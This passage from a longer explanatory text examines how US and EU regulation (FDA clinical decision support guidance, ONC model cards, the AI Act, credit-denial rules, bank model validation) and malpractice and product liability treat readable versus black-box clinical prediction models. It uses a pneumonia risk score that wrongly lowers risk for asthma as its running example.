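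- Explanation of one decision covers the factors that mattered for one person. A doctor would learn that asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk.
- Access to the rules covers the whole calculation. A reviewer would see the sign and size of the asthma term, along with every other term.

Most American and European law on these models requires disclosure or explanation. Disclosure lets a hospital reject the model or limit which patients it is used on. An explanation lets a doctor override one prediction or fix a mistake in one patient's record, and the doctor might also report a suspicious pattern to the developer. Only access lets an expert correct a rule directly, provided the expert has the authority to change the model.

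### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health care professionals. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

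1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

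Because of the fourth criterion, a company can avoid device regulation partly by making its software reviewable. The doctor's check then in effect replaces the agency's, which is risky if doctors rarely catch bad advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations didn't stop a biased model from making clinicians' diagnoses worse. The criterion describes review by one professional deciding about one patient, and it doesn't require anybody to read the whole model before a hospital starts using it.

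### The 2022 guidance and its 2026 revision

The statute doesn't specify how much a professional must be able to see. FDA gives its interpretation in guidance, which isn't legally binding but tells companies which products the agency intends to regulate. The 2022 version significantly narrowed the exemption compared with an earlier draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). In that version, FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which fails the third criterion. FDA therefore considered such a score a device even if any nurse could add up the points.

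The current version is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which FDA issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29 with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find that FDA deleted the 2022 version's sentence about risk scores. FDA still considers software with a single specific output to fail the third criterion. But if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that this policy covers single risk scores.

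For a developer, the result is much the same as an exemption, except that FDA can withdraw the policy. The policy's limits are also unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

FDA also moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. A professional with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for urgent decisions doesn't count as reviewable, even if its formula is short and public. FDA's examples include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, so an alarm based on Epic's first sepsis model would have failed even if Epic had published every weight. This boundary is vague too. FDA says that software predicting a cardiovascular event within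 the next 24 hours fails, but the official at the briefing added that not every 24-hour prediction does.

### What FDA wants a doctor to be able to review

For software that isn't used for urgent decisions, FDA recommends that the company tell the health professional what the product is for, which patients it is meant for, what inputs it needs, and why those inputs are relevant. The company should also describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected values. FDA asks for this background information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

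None of this requires companies to publish their rules. The 2026 version asks for a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods, and advises companies to avoid overloading users with information. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA now expects less detail than in 2022, and call this a welcome change for companies with complex algorithms or technology they want to keep secret.

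One of FDA's examples shows how software can fail the fourth criterion. The software reads a patient's records, including the radiologist's mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its label describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. But the label doesn't adequately disclose which facts the software takes from the record. It also omits details that a doctor would need to judge whether the results apply to other patients, such as how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups. And the doctor can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. All three objections are about missing information that the company could supply, not the algorithm's complexity.

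Software that uses a simple method can also fail the requirement to be open to review. In another example, software ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. It fails because users can't get the full study reports and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

### A readable score and a neural network under the same criteria

FDA's policy on single outputs covers software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. One company might build this software as a point score and another as a neural network, while a third might train a neural network to predict the same risk from chest X-rays.

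| Criterion | Point score | Neural network, same four inputs | Neural network, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzes no images or signals | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Uses medical information | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Supports a recommendation without giving one specific output | Fails, but FDA won't enforce if one score is appropriate | Fails, but FDA won't enforce if one score is appropriate | Fails |
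| Lets the professional review the basis | Easy to meet | Possible, but harder | Can't rescue the product |

The X-ray network is a device because of its input, regardless of how well it can be explained. The other two products differ only in how easily they meet the fourth criterion. The point score can display its whole calculation, so a doctor can see that smoking added 3 points and blood pressure added 2. Its maker still has to describe the patients and testing behind the score.

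The company with the four-input network can supply the same description of its data and tests. To show which variables mattered for a patient, it would probably use a post hoc method such as SHAP. The guidance mentions AI only as one example of a general approach and doesn't address whether such an explanation is good enough. At the March briefing, the official said only that software using a large language model may qualify if it can "sufficiently enable" independent review. SHAP values don't reliably show how a prediction would change if the patient's condition changed, so a doctor could receive everything FDA recommends and still misunderstand what the network would do.

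The criteria wouldn't necessarily stop the asthma rule either. FDA's policy excludes a heart-risk tool that uses genetic variants without established relevance, but asthma is clearly relevant to pneumonia. The asthma term had the wrong sign. If FDA didn't consider the choice between home and hospital too urgent, a pneumonia score containing the rule could qualify. A doctor treating someone with asthma might notice the mistake on the screen, but could only ignore the prediction for that patient.

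FDA oversees software outside the exemption and often reviews it before sale. It has authorized many image-reading devices based on neural networks, so this oversight doesn't require readable rules. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI.

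### The label that hospitals are about to lose

A separate federal program certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes them as covering who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance, and the developer's plans to maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

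The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label. Just as a nutrition label doesn't give the recipe, a model card didn't have to reveal a model's weights or curves, so it wouldn't have shown anyone the asthma rule. It could still have exposed faults that reviewers can find without reading the rules, such as the choice to predict cost instead of illness. The duty also covered only tools supplied as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so it didn't apply to a hospital's own models.

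In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the program, proposed abolishing the model cards. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The lack of evidence is a fair criticism, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which is little time to show that labels change what hospitals buy or improve patient outcomes.

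ONC finalized the HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes it as much narrower than the proposal. ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, although it had wanted to remove 34. But it abolished the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for some parts that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) delays until January 1, 2027.

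Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Companies that want FDA's exemption also have a reason to disclose many of these facts, because FDA's recommendations cover intended use, training data and validation too. But the exemption does not cover sepsis alarms, and hospitals will no longer have a standard federal list for comparing products.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include models that assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

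Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers (the hospitals, banks and other organizations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and its training data. They must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". A provider can therefore comply with a black-box model if it documents the model well and gives deployers a workable way to interpret the results.

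Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, resist the tendency to trust a computer too readily, and override or stop the system. These powers are useful, but overriding one prediction leaves the rule that produced it in place. The overseer can also stop using the model altogether, which would protect patients from the rule but also deprive them of the model's benefits.

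The Act requires providers to document the general logic and main design choices of a high-risk system for the authorities, who can also demand its source code under strict conditions. The doctors who would recognize a medically strange curve do not have these powers. People affected by certain high-risk decisions, including credit decisions, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

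A hospital that gets access to the rules may still have a legal reason not to edit them. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Changing the asthma term might count as a substantial modification if the provider hadn't foreseen such a change in the original assessment. It would be safer for the hospital to send the finding to the provider and ask for a corrected version.

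The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it has postponed them from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required lenders in the United States to give applicants they refuse specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and there is no exception for complicated models.

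The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points system to choose its reasons for denying credit. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scored 110.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
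|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 62 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Income | 50 | 48 | 55 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on late payments (40), followed by credit history (25). Compared with all applicants, the largest loss was on credit history (42), followed by late payments (35). Both rankings are legitimate explanations of the same decision by a fully readable model. With a black-box model, the lender also has to estimate each factor's contribution, which adds a source of error.

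The applicant doesn't learn how many points a factor was worth, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against them. Someone who sees "late payments" listed as a reason but has never paid late can get the record corrected, but can't challenge the rule. The duty to give reasons may still improve rules indirectly. Some of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer already removed odd patterns because their companies had to explain rejections.

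### Independent validation in banks

Bank supervision comes much closer to expert review before deployment. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which informed people who are independent of the model's development look for its weaknesses and get them fixed. Under the guidance, these people need an incentive to find problems, the competence to recognize them, and enough influence to make the bank act.

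In a full validation, validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of inputs make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and check that the bank keeps monitoring it after deployment. They can usually see the documentation, data and code for a model the bank built itself. If a vendor keeps parts of a purchased model secret, the bank is still responsible for validating it, but may have to rely more on the vendor's test results and on its own tests of how the outputs respond to different inputs.

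In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI.

Neither version requires readable models. A validator examining a black box faces the same difficulties as the auditors of the covid-19 detectors, though with better access to the training data. Validation is mainly meant to protect the bank from bad decisions and losses, so a rule that penalizes people for having no debt could pass if it predicts defaults correctly, however unfair it seems.

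Even so, validators can make the bank change or restrict a model before it affects anyone, which an FDA-style bedside reviewer or an applicant with a list of reasons can't do. Hospitals have no comparable supervisor, so a hospital that wants this kind of review has to arrange it by contract. The contract would need to let the hospital's experts see the rules, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and require the vendor to correct the faults they find.

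## How reviewability affects liability

A patient harmed by a model can sue, so a hospital that skips expert review may have to defend that decision in court. The prospect of paying damages can give hospitals and vendors a reason to look for faults, though in some circumstances it discourages them from looking.

### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances. Courts traditionally judged a doctor's conduct by what other doctors normally do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that courts in some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do.

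In a product-liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, and its maker can be liable without having been careless. American law recognizes three kinds of defect: a manufacturing flaw, a bad design and an inadequate warning. The asthma rule would be a bad design, and selling the model without mentioning the rule might be an inadequate warning. In many states, a claimant who challenges a design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and a readable model could be that alternative. On the pneumonia records, the additive model was slightly more accurate than the black boxes, so the vendor of a black box for pneumonia couldn't easily reply that a safer design would have predicted worse, though a vendor of X-ray software could.

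American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. They generally treat a hospital as providing a service rather than selling the products it uses. A patient would therefore usually bring a product claim against the developer and a negligence claim against the doctor and the hospital.

### What each party could have known

People can be negligent about a danger they didn't know of if a careful person would have known of it. When a model is readable, a careful person would know of more of its dangers. The developer has the least excuse for missing them because it has the data and the formula. The hospital can read the rules only if the vendor shows them, and the doctor may see only a score.

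When a model is a black box, everyone except perhaps the developer can say that they couldn't see the rule. That is a good defense if nobody would have suspected the fault, but a poor one if the model treats asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk. That error has been well known since 2015, and a hospital can check for it in a few minutes by running one patient's record with and without asthma, so a patient's lawyer would ask why nobody did.

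Readable rules also expose reviewers to being judged in hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once somebody has pointed out a missed tumor, jurors can see it too and are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist should be forgiven for missing it. Jurors shown a negative asthma term would probably react the same way. They would see one curve with an expert explaining it, whereas the Münster reviewers had to judge 85, many of them borderline.

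### Whether failing to look was a breach

A hospital that never reviewed its model could argue that hardly any hospital does. Courts rarely find doctors negligent for following their profession's custom, but custom isn't a complete defense in malpractice cases. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and it could have prevented permanent blindness.

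The American judge Learned Hand put the same idea as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The Münster review took three people four hours. At an invented $250 an hour, that costs $3,000. If a death costs $1 million in damages, the review is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing one. Three people reading the 4,456-term readmission model at the same pace would cost about $157,000, and the chance would have to be about 16%. Courts seldom do such sums, but a claimant could argue much more easily that a hospital should have read a short model than a huge one.

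The law professor W. Nicholson Price has proposed a duty to validate black-box algorithms. Doctors can't assess the substance of an opaque algorithm, so he argues that hospitals and doctors should check its procedural quality, such as the developer's expertise and whether anyone independent has tested it. Riskier uses call for more validation. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and his co-authors have also urged doctors to push for rigorous vetting of outside products before purchase.

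A hospital that followed this advice would have caught the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, as Michigan did. It could still have missed the asthma rule, because that rule improves accuracy wherever doctors treat asthma aggressively. If the duty required only validation, a hospital could meet it and still send asthmatic patients home. The reason for limiting the duty to procedure is that the model's rules are hidden, which isn't true of a model whose rules the hospital can read.

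### The doctor who follows or rejects the advice

In a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA, Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen considered a doctor whose AI recommends an unusual treatment. They argued that because the law favors standard care, a doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient runs a greater risk of liability. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its potential.

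The incentive could reverse as AI becomes common. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using a tool once it is accurate and widely used.

Patients with asthma and pneumonia normally receive close attention, so a doctor who sends one home on a model's advice departs from standard treatment. Under Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, that doctor faces a high risk of liability, despite having had the least chance to inspect the rule. A display showing that the model treats asthma as lowering risk would help a good doctor catch the error. It would also make it harder for a doctor who missed it to claim not to have known about it.

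### Proving cause

The patient first has to show that the bad rule changed the decision. With an additive model, simple arithmetic shows whether the rule changed the model's recommendation. In the earlier worked example, deleting the asthma term was enough to change it from "send home" to "admit". The doctor's testimony would then have to show that the recommendation changed the decision.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that opacity undermines efforts to determine what caused an error. This is a little too pessimistic for a fault tied to one named input, such as asthma, because an expert can rerun the patient's record without it. But the claimant needs access to the version of the model that was in use when the error occurred, and the vendor may have replaced it. Causation is much harder to prove when the model also infers asthma from other inputs, or when the suspected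 cue is the lighting in a photo.

The patient's family also has to show that staying in hospital would have prevented the death, and reading the model can't help with that. The usual test is whether this is more likely than not. Suppose 12% of similar patients die if sent home and 4% if admitted. Then sending patients home causes 8 of every 12 deaths in that group, or 67%, and the family can meet the test. If the figures are 6% and 4%, the share is 33%, and the family fails unless the court allows a claim for a lost chance of survival. An expert may have to estimate the death rate for patients sent home, because hospital records contain few asthmatic patients who went without special care.

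### Records that show both care and knowledge

An edit history like GAM Changer's can be a hospital's best evidence, because it shows that qualified people reviewed the model before it was used on patients, what they changed, and why. It can also help the claimant most, since a note like "asthma looks protective, leave for now" would show that the hospital knew about the flaw and left it in.

Even sensible decisions can look bad in a review record. The Münster team kept seven functions that it had marked as contradicting medical knowledge. A jury that saw only the marks might conclude that the doctors had ignored a danger. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down why they kept a rule and which patients it could affect.

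Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, although the court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible if the defendant denies it. If a hospital fixes the asthma term the day after a patient's death, the family therefore can't use the fix to prove negligence. The rule doesn't cover notes and edits from before the death. State peer-review laws keep some internal hospital reviews out of court, but whether they would protect a review of a model depends on the state and on how the hospital organized the review.

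A hospital that reports the fault to the vendor also creates a record that the vendor knew about it. If the vendor keeps supplying the same model to other hospitals without a warning, patients at those hospitals will have a much stronger case against the vendor.

### Editing a vendor's model

An American hospital that edits a purchased model probably doesn't become its manufacturer, as long as it uses the model only on its own patients. But the hospital is responsible for editing with reasonable care, and if the edited model causes harm, the vendor can argue that it was no longer the product the vendor sold.

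If the hospital admits patients at 5% risk, deleting the asthma term would still send home the healthier patient in the earlier example. A jury could then ask why the hospital gave asthma zero weight when its own doctors believed that it raises the risk. Leaving the vendor's term alone would be no safer, because the hospital would already know about the fault. The most defensible course is probably to stop using the score for patients with asthma and ask the vendor for a corrected version.

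### European law from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective model can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. Three of its rules directly concern model readability.

- Disclosure. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can get a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present it in an easily understandable form, if that is proportionate.
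- Presumed defect. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- Excessive difficulty. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can rebut this.

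With an additive model, disclosure alone might be enough, since the documents would include the asthma term. With a neural network, the documents might include millions of weights that no expert could interpret, and the claimant would turn to the third rule. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. Complexity therefore protects the maker less than it otherwise would, though a bad outcome alone won't show that a defect is likely.

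A maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This defense depends on what anyone could have found, not on what the maker knew. It would be hard to argue if the defect was visible in a curve on the screen, and nearly as hard if a simple test would have exposed it, as with the asthma effect.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, such as the AI Act's, that test applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An edit that only made the model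 safer shouldn't meet the second condition. A hospital that counts as a manufacturer because of its edit can still avoid liability for defects in parts the edit didn't affect.

None of this covers a negligence claim against a doctor or hospital that failed to check a model. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National law still governs these claims, so a European patient may find it easier to sue the maker of a black-box model than the hospital that bought it without checking it.

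### How jurors react to a doctor who disagrees with AI

Most malpractice claims settle, but the settlement depends on what a jury would probably do. Tobia and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor got a dosage recommendation from an AI, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected it, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

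Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants. They also added German doctors, because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, whereas American jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides.

| Dose given and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
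|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support added 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, but only 0.42 in 2023. The drop may reflect a change in attitudes or differences in the samples and question wording. In both years, doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose were judged no more favorably than those who followed the advice. This is evidence against the fear that malpractice law will stop doctors from following AI, at least where jurors decide. But the participants heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate. Tobia and colleagues also excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing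 comprehension checks, though the results were similar with everyone included.

In a second group of experiments, participants gave a judgment closer to a verdict. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

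Telling people how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling people its false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are wrong) cut support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presented 282 people with the brain-bleed case, in which an AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI, 52.9% did, although the mistake and the injury were the same. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

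None of these experiments varied whether anyone could read the model's rules. The last one suggests that jurors give credit for careful procedure as well as for being right, so a documented review might help a hospital even if the reviewers missed the fault. A doctor who overruled a readable model could also show the jury which rule was wrong, in addition to the model's error rate. Researchers could test both ideas with the same method.

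In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

### Decided cases

No court appears to have decided whether a hospital was negligent for failing to review an interpretable model, or for keeping a bad rule after reviewing it. Researchers use mock cases because most real ones settle privately or take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

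*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the decision closest to this issue, a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause makes some sense if doctors can examine the basis for a result, but less if the tool's rules are secret and they can't.

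In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable in healthcare. Speaking about AI in general, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim in November 2026 that courts around the country are now finding companies responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy.

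### Who should pay when nobody can see inside

The main argument for moving liability to developers is that models are opaque. If only the developer can find a fault, making doctors pay for it punishes people who couldn't have prevented it and gives the developer little reason to look. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* attributes to Abràmoff and colleagues a proposal that holds the developer responsible if the clinician used the software properly, but the clinician responsible if the software only assisted. Most risk scores only assist, so the doctor would usually still be liable for harm from the asthma rule.

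The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a clinical AI liability framework on October 29, 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA thinks physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control. The AMA wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026).

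Whether a model's rules are readable affects who is best placed to catch an error in them. If the formula is secret, only the vendor can check it. If the vendor discloses the model as 56 curves, a hospital with good lung specialists may be better placed than the vendor to notice that the asthma curve is wrong. A vendor might therefore disclose its rules partly to share liability, and a hospital that asks for the rules should expect to be responsible for reviewing them.

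*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnity clauses in vendor contracts. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a court orders the vendor to pay a family $600,000 and the hospital to pay $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it has to repay the $600,000, and the vendor loses nothing from a fault that only the vendor could have found. The new European directive stops makers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but a maker and a hospital can still agree on which of them bears the cost.

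In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures patients despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product should, in its view, be responsible for that product's errors.

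The Federation of State Medical Boards has issued principles that would make the physician solely liable, according to the AMA's Ehrenfeld in Law360. Cohen told Law360 that the emphasis on physicians surprised him. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and he also pointed to developers. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

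Protecting doctors from liability also has a downside for patients. A doctor who can't be sued for following a score has less reason to question it, and using a score "as intended" could include following an obviously wrong one. If the vendor's license also protected the vendor, as in Alabama, an injured patient might be able to claim only from the hospital.

### Three hospitals and one patient

In this hypothetical, the same case occurs at three hospitals. A woman with asthma and pneumonia gets a predicted risk below the hospital's threshold for admission. Her doctor follows the score and sends her home, where she dies. Admission would probably have saved her. The first hospital used an additive model, but nobody had looked at its curves. At the second, reviewers saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk and left the term in the model. The third used a neural network that had a good AUC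 when the hospital tested it on its own past patients.

| | Readable, unread | Readable, reviewed, unchanged | Black box, tested for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital knew | Nothing, but the curve was available | The rule and its direction | The AUC |
| Its best defense | Few hospitals read their models | A recorded medical reason for keeping the term | A careful test on local patients |
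| The family's best reply | Reading one curve takes minutes | The reason overlooked treatment | That test couldn't detect this fault |
| Showing that the rule mattered | Recalculate without the term | Recalculate without the term | Rerun the record without asthma, with access to the model |

The second hospital is the most exposed to liability. It kept the term because asthmatic patients die less often in its records. That is true, but it explains why the model is accurate, not why it is safe to send anyone home. The hospital would have a stronger defense if its reviewers had investigated and found good evidence that asthmatic patients were at low risk even without special care.

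The first hospital's liability depends on whether the court accepts custom as a defense. The third has the best record of care by Price's standard, though the family could argue that it ignored a famous warning by testing a pneumonia model without trying asthma. All three doctors have the same problem because each departed from the usual care for asthma. The developer may be liable for the design in every case, and giving a hospital a set of curves does not warn it that one of them is dangerous.

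If courts follow this pattern, a hospital that reviewed its model is more likely to be held liable once a patient is harmed than one that didn't. But a defendant's overall risk depends on both the likelihood of harm and the likelihood of liability once harm has happened, which Tobia and colleagues distinguish. Suppose a court would hold a hospital liable 80% of the time if its reviewers had looked at the fatal rule and left it in place, but 40% of the time if nobody had looked. A hospital whose reviewers fix half of such faults then faces the same risk as one that never reviews its models, because it causes half as much harm and half of 80% is 40%.

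Data scientists in the earlier experiment found only a quarter of the planted data faults. If a hospital's reviewers fixed the same share of dangerous rules, they would prevent a quarter of the injuries but raise the hospital's risk of liability for each rule from 40% without a review to 60% (an 80% chance for the 75% of rules they missed). If courts instead treated not reading a readable model as no better than reading it badly, with an 80% chance of liability either way, the same review would cut the hospital's risk from 80% to 60%.
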